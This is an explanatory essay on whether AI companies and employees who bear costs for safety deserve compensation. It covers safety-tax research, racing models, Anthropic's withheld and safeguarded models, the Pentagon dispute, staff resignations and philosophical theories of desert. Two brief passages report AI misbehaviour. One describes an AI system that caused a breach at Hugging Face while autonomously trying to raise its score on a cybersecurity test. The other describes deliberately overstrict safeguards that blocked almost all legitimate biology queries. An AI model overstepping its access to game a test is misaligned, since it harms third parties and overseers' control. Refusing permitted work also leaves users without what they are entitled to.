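# Compensating AI developers and staff for costly contributions to safety

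## Who bears the cost of AI safety, and what they could be given in return

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes delay a product, turn away customers or spend heavily on safeguards so that their systems do less harm. Some employees lose pay, shares or a career because they report a problem. Whether these companies or employees should get anything in return is unsettled. The question draws on the philosophy of desert (what people deserve, and why), the economics of incentives, and older arguments about paying people who give blood or organs.

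A costly safety contribution is an act that lowers the risk from AI and leaves the company or person who does it worse off than an available alternative would have. This excludes safeguards that pay for themselves by winning customers, and expensive but useless tests.

### Why safety costs a developer anything

Researchers call the cost a safety tax, or alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system (roughly, one that does what people intend) over an unaligned alternative. The cost can be money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to release the unaligned version. If it were so high that an aligned system was useless, the only choice would be between a dangerous system and none. According to the entry, real systems will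 probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning ability a model lost when it was trained to refuse harmful requests. The model, which reasons step by step before answering, initially gave harmful answers to 60.4% of test requests and averaged 63.4% on three sets of mathematics and science problems. It was then trained on a thousand harmful requests paired with refusals. Short, flat refusals cut the harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average score fell to 32.5%. Longer, reasoned refusals lowered the average score by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of test requests. The training took less than fifteen minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the safety tax was lost performance.

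How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training depends on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to adjust the safety training data so that the model keeps more of this ability. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score holds or rises. At each training step, their method compares the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. On models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), safety improved and general reasoning did not decline. A company may therefore report a large safety tax only because it used a poor method, and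 it is hard to see why anyone else should compensate it for a loss it could have avoided without making its models less safe.

Some safety costs recur for as long as the product is on sale. The AI company Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers to detect and block help with biological weapons. These account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

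### Why competition makes it cost more

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers racing to build a powerful system. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers. In the basic version, any developer can cause the disaster. A developer that puts computing power into safety instead of performance therefore protects the prize for its rivals as well as itself, but reduces only its own chance of winning.

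Under their formula, the same safety measure reduces a developer's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. Suppose a developer gives up a tenth of its performance for safety. With no rivals, it is still certain to win. Against one equal rival, its chance drops from 50% to about 47.4%, a relative loss of roughly 5%. Against nine equal rivals, its chance drops from 10% to about 9.1%, a relative loss of roughly 9%.

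In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the model, Jensen notes that a small lead for one developer can be even worse than a close race, because those behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. These results are theoretical. The three researchers computed the equilibria numerically and used no data from real companies. They also allow for markets where the tax is small or absent, such as self-driving cars, where few people would buy a car that performed well but was unsafe.

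Amodei worries about the same mechanism in practice. Nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers, so a rival can lower its costs by removing them. Anthropic therefore refuses to slow the most advanced AI development alone, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). On that reading, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic wants the whole industry to move together.

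One reply is that the safety tax need not apply to everything a system does. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using expensive, specialised systems only for the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which are less than 1% of the total. If safe handling cost ten times as much and applied to exactly 1% of tasks of equal size, the total cost would rise by 9%, whereas applying it to every task would multiply the total by ten. This helps only if a developer can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous, and it does little for a company that has to hold back a whole model.

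### Who pays in the end

A forgone advantage is a gain given up for safety, such as the sales a company would have made while it held back a model. An absorbed cost is money, time or career loss that somebody bears, such as a company's spending on running classifiers. That spending appears in the company's accounts, but the lost sales don't, so putting a figure on them means estimating what the company would have sold otherwise. Staff can face both kinds. An engineer who turns down a better-paid job at a less careful company forgoes an advantage, and one who pays a lawyer before speaking up absorbs a cost.

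"The company" is a convenient name for whoever ends up poorer, and there are three main candidates.

Shareholders are the first to bear the cost, because whatever lowers profit lowers the value of their shares. Amodei says that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, which is a cost to its shareholders. How much a shareholder loses also depends on when they bought. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' interests against a public mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they do, people who buy at the lower price have already been compensated for the company's future restraint, and the loss falls on those who held shares before the discount appeared.

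If a company pays partly in shares, many of those earlier holders are likely to be staff. An employee may have most of their life savings in the company that also pays their salary, so a fall in the share price hurts them more than it hurts an outside investor, who can spread money over hundreds of companies. Staff can also bear a company's costs through smaller bonuses or fewer jobs.

Customers pay for safety measures if the company raises its prices, and they are also worse off if the product arrives late, works less well or refuses harmless requests. A company can't easily charge more to cover an expensive safeguard that its rivals don't run, since buyers can go elsewhere. If every company has to run the same safeguard, they can all raise prices, and customers bear more of the cost.

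A payment to a company may therefore miss the people who bore the loss. The money raises the value of the shares for whoever holds them when it arrives. A former employee who sold at a low price, or a customer who waited six months, gets nothing from it.

### What a payment can be for

The same sum of money can serve as compensation, a reward, or an incentive. Compensation makes up for a loss and should match it. A reward recognizes an act, and it can exceed the person's loss, fall short of it, or go to someone who lost nothing. An incentive is meant to change what someone does, so it has to be offered before the act. The right amount is the least that changes the decision, which is zero for anyone who would have done the same unpaid. Praise recognizes the moral credit a person merits and requires no money.

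The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human bodies*, a 2011 British report on donation for medicine and research, draws similar distinctions. It separates recompense for a donor's losses, reward beyond those losses, and purchase, which is payment for the thing itself. (It reserves "compensation" for losses such as discomfort and calls the repayment of expenses "reimbursement". Here "compensation" covers both.) The political theorist Ruth Grant starts by defining incentives. According to a Cato Institute review, *Strings Attached* counts something as an incentive only if it is an offer designed to change a choice, and excludes deserved rewards and compensation. The reviewer objects that this clashes with everyday usage. It does, but Grant's definition separates reasons that everyday usage lumps together.

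In practice, one payment may serve several purposes. A prize for last year's safety work rewards the winner and, if the organisers promise another next year, gives everyone else an incentive. The reasons for paying still lead to different answers about how large the prize should be and whether to pay someone who would have done the work anyway.

Someone deserves a thing when they ought to receive it because of a fact about them, called the basis of desert, whether or not any rule grants it. An entitlement is a claim that an existing rule, law or contract creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* illustrates the difference with a wealthy grandfather who leaves everything to a rich grandchild who always treated him badly, and nothing to a poor one who always cared for him. The first grandchild is entitled to the fortune but doesn't deserve it, while the second may well deserve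 a share but isn't entitled to any.

According to the entry, a claim about desert often specifies a distributor, the person or institution that should provide what is deserved. But a person can deserve a better life without anyone in particular being responsible for providing it. Similarly, people can agree that an AI company or employee deserves a reward for making AI safer without knowing who should pay for it.

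If paying one employee would encourage others to speak up, that is a reason to pay, but it doesn't make the employee deserving. Similarly, punishing an innocent person might deter crime, yet few would say that the person therefore deserves punishment. Loss is harder to separate from desert, since victims of someone else's negligence seem to deserve compensation even though they did nothing to earn it. People also disagree about which facts, such as effort, contribution or sacrifice, can make someone deserving.

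### An invented case

A company with $3 billion in yearly revenue is about to release a new AI model. It is a small competitor by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, which is about $3 billion every sixteen days.

One of the company's evaluators, an employee who tests models before release, finds a dangerous flaw and reports it. An outside testing group, working for its usual fee, finds the same flaw. The company delays the model and forgoes $30 million. Making the report costs the evaluator $1 million in equity, which was most of her savings. The delay prevents harm valued at $120 million.

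It is hard to say who deserves what in this case, and from whom. The company gave up $30 million, which is thirty times what the evaluator gave up but 1% of the company's yearly revenue. The testing group made the same discovery and lost nothing. The people whom the flaw would have hurt gained most, and they will probably never know that they were spared.

### The main positions

One argument for paying companies, evaluators and testing groups is that they deserve it for what they have done. This argument would hold even if the money changed nobody's behaviour. Its defenders have to say whether payment should reward effort, results or sacrifice, since the case for paying differs with each. They also have to find someone to distribute the money.

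Others would justify payment by its additionality, the extent to which it produces safety that would not have happened without it. The company in the example has already delayed its model, so paying it now achieves nothing unless the payment changes what this company or others do next time. On this view, the evaluator's lost savings matter only if they make her colleagues afraid to speak up. Many people will find that cold, but it requires supporters of payment to say what they expect the money to achieve.

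A more modest position is to reimburse only losses. This has a precedent in British policy on living organ donors. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supported repaying donors' costs in full, including lost earnings, but opposed paying them more. It worried that rewards might damage unpaid donation without necessarily bringing in many more donors. In the invented case, this rule would restore the evaluator's $1 million and give the testing group nothing. It would also seem to give the company $30 million, unless repayment covers only absorbed costs and not forgone advantages.

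Another option is praise without money. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that people fundamentally deserve an attitude, such as approval, and that they deserve prizes and other treatment only as fitting expressions of it. If that is right, public thanks might be all that the company is owed. Thanks alone seems inadequate for someone who has lost most of her savings, though a defender of Feinberg's view can answer that her loss calls for compensation, which is separate from what her act deserves.

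The last position is to pay nothing, because developers already owe the public safety. On this view, a company has no right to money it could earn only by endangering other people, so it gives up nothing that was properly its own when it delays a dangerous model. Amodei calls the temptation to drop classifiers a negative externality problem, in which part of the cost of a decision falls on outsiders. Seen that way, a developer who fixes a flaw has only stopped passing its costs to strangers. The argument depends on the baseline, which is the level of safety a developer already owes and must exceed before it contributes anything. The argument is strongest when applied to the company's $30 million. It applies less clearly to the evaluator, because even if the company owed the public a safe model, it doesn't follow that she owed the public her savings.

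## What developers and staff have given up so far

Companies rarely publish what safety has cost them, and the largest estimates on record were made by Anthropic's executives during a lawsuit. Motive is also hard to establish, because an action that makes an AI system safer may also please customers, save computing power or protect the company's reputation.

### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and chose not to put it on general sale. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others got access to test their own products first, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Startup Intros (2026) reported that this programme, Project Glasswing, gave access to more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, and that Anthropic committed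 $100 million in usage credits to it.

Anthropic absorbs the cost of serving the credits, which is presumably less than their face value. Even at face value, they equal about 0.6% of the $16.286 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs*, 2026). The forgone advantage is harder to estimate. It is the extra money the public would have spent if they could have bought a Mythos-level model between 7 April and 9 June, when Anthropic released one with safeguards. Customers could still buy the company's older models in those nine weeks, so the loss is smaller than the sales Mythos would have made.

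There is decent evidence that safety was a reason for restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the company's case that the software industry needed time to prepare. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model without offering the model commercially, which it had never done before.

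Anthropic may have gained from the restriction too. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called it an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but said it could pay off in the long run. Sceptics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* go further and read such announcements as business strategy. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes the company's conduct as economically understandable when demand for computing power exceeds supply, and says the unusual part is how Anthropic justifies it. If Anthropic was short of processors, holding back one model would have cost it less, because it could have used them to sell another.

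Anthropic's valuation was about $380 billion when it announced Mythos Preview, and a later funding round put it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Revenue was growing very fast at the same time, so nobody can say how much of that rise, if any, came from holding the model back. But if holding it back did any damage, it didn't stop investors from valuing the company much more highly.

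OpenAI and Google have held models back as well. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment. Some of that work made the model more accurate and easier to direct, so it was product development as well as safety. Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI's ChatGPT took the lead in the market in late 2022, and Google did not open its own chatbot, Bard, to the public until the following March. Google's delay is a poor example of sacrifice for safety, though it may be one of the most expensive in the industry's history. Its executives gave staff a commercial reason for caution at the time, saying that a company of Google's size had more reputation to lose from a chatbot that made things up.

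In July 2026, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach happened while an AI system was autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A developer that pauses training loses time against its rivals, but how much OpenAI lost depends on how long the pause lasted and how much computing power went to other work. A company that pauses to secure its systems also protects itself.

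### Safeguards on a model already on sale

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same underlying abilities as the more restricted Mythos 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and send some to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted at launch that it had deliberately made these safeguards stricter than ideal and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

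Fable 5's safeguards affected biologists most. The model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because much of the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The effect across all users was smaller, with the safeguards triggering in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to a company figure in exploringchatgpt's *Anthropic Released Fable 5*.

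The later version 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks, with its public safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with the lighter safeguards that approved users get, scored 60.9%, as Kelly reported on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five percentage points, or 8% of the higher score. By then Anthropic had also reduced the false alarms from its cybersecurity safeguards by 60%, so part of the original loss was temporary.

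Some of the burden fell on outsiders, including people who check AI systems. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private test questions. Mowshowitz lists data retention, unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI among the reasons Anthropic did relatively poorly in the third quarter. Data retention plausibly lost Anthropic some business, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other causes.

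Whether the safeguards left Anthropic worse off depends on the alternative. Anthropic would have earned more by selling Fable 5 without them, at least until something went wrong. But the safeguards made money compared with keeping the model off the market, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The company says that blocking biology queries let it offer the model to everyone else.

Anthropic also temporarily withdrew its newest models in June, after the US government imposed an export control. It sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). The episode probably cost Anthropic a good deal, but a loss that a company fights to avoid isn't a contribution, even if the order made people safer.

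### Customers turned away

Of these cases, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has the best-documented losses. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told the department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and on the 26th Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, drawing on a court opinion. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier and that the government had never before applied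 to a US company.

Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to SC Media's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI use restrictions*. In court filings summarised by TechRound, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of expected 2026 revenue was at risk from Pentagon-related work alone, and that the company could lose up to $5 billion in sales if the government discouraged other companies from dealing with it. The chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, wrote that customers had paused negotiations, cancelled meetings or demanded escape clauses. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reported that Anthropic was then on track for almost $20 billion in annual revenue, so a $5 billion loss would have been about a quarter of that.

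Anthropic made these forecasts while trying to persuade judges that the government was harming it, which is a reason to expect them to be high. Its revenue then grew so much that, at the third quarter's pace, $5 billion is less than one month's revenue. It might have grown faster without the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company continues to warn in its share prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in contracts. By June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

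In August a federal judge in California called the government's action unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A win could let Anthropic sell to the Pentagon again, but it wouldn't recover the sales Anthropic had already lost.

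The evidence of motive is stronger here than for Mythos. Anthropic knew the deadline and knew it would be punished for refusing, and it could have kept the contract by signing. It may also have been protecting its brand or its standing with its staff, but a company that cared only about revenue would have found it easier to sign.

It is less clear how much the refusal improved safety. OpenAI struck its own deal to supply the department after the dispute, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, so the military did not go without AI. The appeals court's majority even saw a danger in Anthropic's position, because it thought the department reasonably feared that the company might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised national security work. Someone who thinks the two bans were wise can still count the refusal as a costly stand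 on principle, but to be a costly safety contribution it must also have lowered the risk.

Google made a similar decision in October 2018, when it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract, so it gave up only a chance at winning and might well have lost anyway. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge in those principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

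### Costs promised for later

A company that promises to accept a future loss can earn goodwill long before it bears that loss. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum.

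Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and come to favour competitiveness over safety. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels on its own. Anthropic gave the example of security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible".

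The remaining reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, those others would set the pace and the world could end up less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". It added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

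The argument fits the racing model of Jensen and colleagues, in which a developer that spends more on safety lowers its own chance of winning. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it says the difference now is that other companies and governments did not join in as it had hoped. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some now regard such commitments from any AI company as worthless.

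The pledge had effects while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards it introduced as reasonable, but it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the cost might have become severe.

Its replacement separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Later in 2026 the company wrote, in a statement quoted by Lawfare, that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause would still delay revenue, but Anthropic wouldn't fall behind its rivals, so keeping this promise would require a much smaller sacrifice than keeping the one it dropped. In July more than 1,200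 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Signing presumably carried little risk for staff whose executives had also signed.

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Given OpenAI's present size, keeping the promise could mean giving up most of its expected profits. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it has come, and it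 isn't known to have invoked the clause. In 2025 it also reserved the right to relax some of its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Staff who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance and forecasting researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. OpenAI's exit agreement would have barred him for life from criticising the company. Departing staff who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

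Kelsey Piper of *Vox* made the terms public in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he had accepted a serious risk of losing it by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement before OpenAI changed its terms. His refusal also helped former colleagues who had signed, because they could now speak. Whether that has made AI safer depends on what they said and who listened. Kokotajlo also gained from the episode, which made him well known and gave weight to his later warnings.

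Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The equity was a forgone advantage, since he would have had to stay to earn it, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take away equity that Kokotajlo had already earned. With Anthropic valued at nearly a trillion dollars, even a modest grant could have been worth a great deal.

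Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, and leaving the money behind made him more believable. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into greater risks, but he wasn't reporting wrongdoing. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, where he had also worked, and said he didn't believe it was cutting corners. Legal protection for whistleblowers usually covers reports of misconduct, so it would offer little to someone in his position.

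Other departures are harder to value. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of safety work there, and called the race towards general intelligence a very risky gamble. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril, and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. All three presumably gave up good salaries, but none is known to have said how much they lost. Hitzig was more concerned about advertising than catastrophic risk, and Sharma wanted to change his own life as well as make the world safer.

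### Working for less elsewhere

Many safety researchers work in government, universities or non-profits, having either left an AI company or never joined one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Anthropic has advertised research posts in San Francisco from about $300,000, before equity. Even the top of the institute's range, around $190,000, is more than $100,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's.

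The salary gap overstates the loss for some people and understates it for others. London salaries are lower in general, and a researcher who had no offer from Anthropic didn't give up a salary there. Someone who did turn down an offer may have lost more in equity than in salary, because equity granted before a company's value multiplies can be worth far more than years of pay. Some researchers work elsewhere to stay independent of the companies they judge, while others prefer academic freedom or living near family. Some people have also given up money without changing jobs, such as an investor who declined Anthropic shares.

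### Which losses lasted

Coxon's loss is among the clearest. He gave up equity he would have received if he had waited two months, and publicity doesn't make up for that. The losses of researchers who turned down a definite company offer are similarly clear. Among companies, Anthropic has the best claim because it lost its Pentagon contract work, and a competitor made its own deal. Anthropic's later growth doesn't cancel the loss, since there is little reason to think that the refusal caused much of that growth.

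Mythos Preview is a mixed case, because its developer lost some sales by restricting it but gained publicity and goodwill from some of the largest technology companies. Google's withdrawal from JEDI is also mixed, because the company might not have won the contract anyway. Google certainly lost an advantage by releasing its chatbot late, but concern for its reputation explains the delay about as well as concern for safety does. OpenAI's training pause also counts as mixed until someone establishes how long it lasted. The abandoned pause pledge and the Charter clause don't belong in any group, because neither company has yet given up what it promised to.

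Some spending on safety later paid for itself. Anthropic developed classifiers to meet its 2023 policy, and similar classifiers later allowed it to sell Fable 5 to the public. OpenAI's months of work on GPT-4 made the product better as well as safer. Kokotajlo came out ahead financially, though he couldn't have counted on it. OpenAI's value has multiplied since 2024, and the equity he was prepared to lose rose with it. A scheme that repaid only actual losses would pay him nothing for that equity, although he had been willing to give up most of what his family owned.

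## Contribution, effort and sacrifice as grounds for desert

Kokotajlo risked losing most of his family's wealth but kept it. Coxon permanently gave up his equity, though nobody knows whether that made AI safer. In the hypothetical case, an outside testing group found a dangerous flaw and lost nothing by doing so. Which of them deserves a reward depends on whether people deserve rewards for their contribution, their effort or their sacrifice.

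The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sorts most modern theories of deserved income into three groups. According to contribution theories, pay should match the value a person's work adds to what society produces. Effort theories tie pay to how hard the person worked, and compensation theories tie it to the burdens the person bore in doing the work. Philosophers designed these theories for ordinary jobs, and some fit contributions to AI safety better than others.

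### Contribution

Under the contribution principle, people working on AI safety deserve rewards in proportion to the harm they prevent. In the invented case, the delay prevented $120 million of harm, at a cost of $30 million to the company and $1 million to the evaluator who reported the flaw.

Dividing the credit requires working out what the company, the evaluator and the testing group each added. Thomas Hurka, in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic* (2003), measures a worker's contribution by comparing how far other people get what they want when she works with how far they would have if she hadn't worked and others had adjusted. By this test neither the evaluator nor the testing group added anything, because either one's report would have stopped the release without the other's. The company could have ignored both reports, so it gets credit for the full $120 million, even though the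 danger came from its own model. Other ways of dividing the credit avoid this result, but a contribution theorist needs a reason to prefer one of them.

Some contribution theorists measure contribution by market price instead, which implies that the testing group deserves exactly its usual fee. McLeod (1995), in *On being deserving*, objects with the example of Ivan, who sets the yearly price of corn in a Soviet-style economy. A free market would have no use for his job, so its market value is zero. Yet the work takes skill and care, and Ivan seems to deserve a wage for it. The evaluator's report is similar. Her employer had commercial reasons not to want it, and the people it protected didn't know they needed it, so a low price would be a poor measure of her contribution.

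The most common objection to rewarding contribution is that results depend on luck. Suppose two equally careful evaluators each check half of a model, and the only flaw is in one half. Only the evaluator who happens to get that half prevents any harm. McLeod cites a similar puzzle from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which two friends search equally hard for a woman's lost book and one of them finds it. Slote was unsure whether the finder deserved more from her than the other friend did.

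Hurka replies that people already accept luck in criminal punishment. A gunman whose bullet hits gets a longer sentence than one whose bullet misses. If luck can affect how many years in prison someone deserves, it can also affect how much money someone deserves. The evaluator who found the flaw also chose to look for it, and without that choice there would have been no result to reward. The comparison with punishment should persuade anyone who thinks murder deserves a heavier punishment than attempted murder. Those who think the two gunmen deserve the same punishment will probably think the two evaluators deserve the same reward.

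### Effort

An effort theory treats the two evaluators equally, since they worked equally hard. It has trouble with people who work hard because they are bad at the job. McLeod compares two garbage collectors who move the same number of bags, one easily and the other with three times the effort. On an effort theory, the second would deserve perhaps three times the pay. He also describes two tireless executives, one who makes large profits and one whose plans keep failing. The theory implies that both deserve generous pay, though the unsuccessful one may deserve a demotion. Similarly, a developer that made its model safe by a slow and clumsy method would deserve more than one that made its model equally safe in a week.

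Effort theorists can restrict which effort counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the goal usually has to be worthwhile, and that philosophers rarely accept quixotic effort as a basis for desert. Effort theorists could also ignore any effort beyond what a competent person would have needed, so that being clumsy wouldn't make someone more deserving. But competence depends partly on talent, so desert would still depend partly on luck.

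Effort also seems to be the wrong measure in many of these cases. The evaluator may have written her report in an afternoon, and Kokotajlo only had to leave a document unsigned, but both stood to lose a great deal.

Hurka counts such burdens as effort, which he defines broadly as everything about the work that is bad for the worker, including hardship and risks to health. He then multiplies effort by contribution, so a person deserves nothing if either is zero. His formula therefore gives nothing to someone who toils at counting blades of grass, which contributes nothing, or to someone whose skin painlessly gives off a pleasant scent, which takes no effort. If the evaluator and the testing group contributed equally, but her effort in this sense was ten times the group's, she deserves ten times as much.

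Hurka thinks that desert of income is purely comparative, meaning that it determines how much people should earn relative to each other but not the absolute amounts. Workers in a poor country and a rich one can all have what they deserve, at very different incomes, as long as pay within each country is in proportion to contribution and effort. His theory could therefore be used to rank claims on a fund for safety work, but not to decide how large the fund should be.

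### Sacrifice

Feinberg made the classic argument for paying people according to their burdens in his 1963 essay *Justice and Personal Desert*, which Babcock quotes at length on the website Libertarianism.org. Feinberg's example is the garbage collector, who does a disagreeable but necessary job. Higher pay attracts people to the work, but Feinberg thought the collector also deserves it as compensation for his unpleasant circumstances if he is stuck with the job through bad luck, lack of skill or lack of opportunity. He argued that doctors likewise deserve higher incomes because of their heavy responsibilities and years of poorly paid training, not because of their superior abilities.

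Feinberg thought that income couldn't plausibly be a prize or a reward, so people could deserve it only as compensation. He drew the "startling" conclusion that if desert were all that mattered, everyone's overall share of social benefits would be equal. The garbage collector would get just enough extra money to bring him up to the level of other people, and nobody would get more for being talented or productive. Feinberg did not recommend this, because unequal pay encourages industry and useful skills, and it might create so much wealth that even the smallest shares would be larger than equal ones. He regarded desert as one important consideration among several.

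Feinberg's theory seems to give the testing group nothing beyond its fee, and it may not give the evaluator her $1 million either, because it compares her with other people rather than with her own earlier position. If she still has a good salary and a house, she may be better off than most people even after losing her savings, in which case she deserves no more. Repaying her in full needs a different argument, such as the one the political philosopher Robert Goodin gives in Chapman (1991), *Compensatory Justice*. Goodin thinks compensation protects the plans people have built around what they expected to have, whether or not the earlier distribution was just. Elizabeth Anderson replies in the same volume that compensation also serves people's basic needs and their autonomy. These are reasons to restore the evaluator's savings that don't depend on her deserving them.

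James Dick, who placed himself in the socialist tradition, went further than Feinberg, calling compensation "the most powerful and important ground for justifying differences in incomes". Carens (1985), in *Compensatory Justice and Social Institutions*, objected that a central authority would struggle to judge supply and demand well enough to run Dick's scheme. Carens added that if society pays for someone's training, justice doesn't require it to pay that person more later to make up for the cost. Similarly, if a charity pays the evaluator's legal bills, she can't claim compensation for them.

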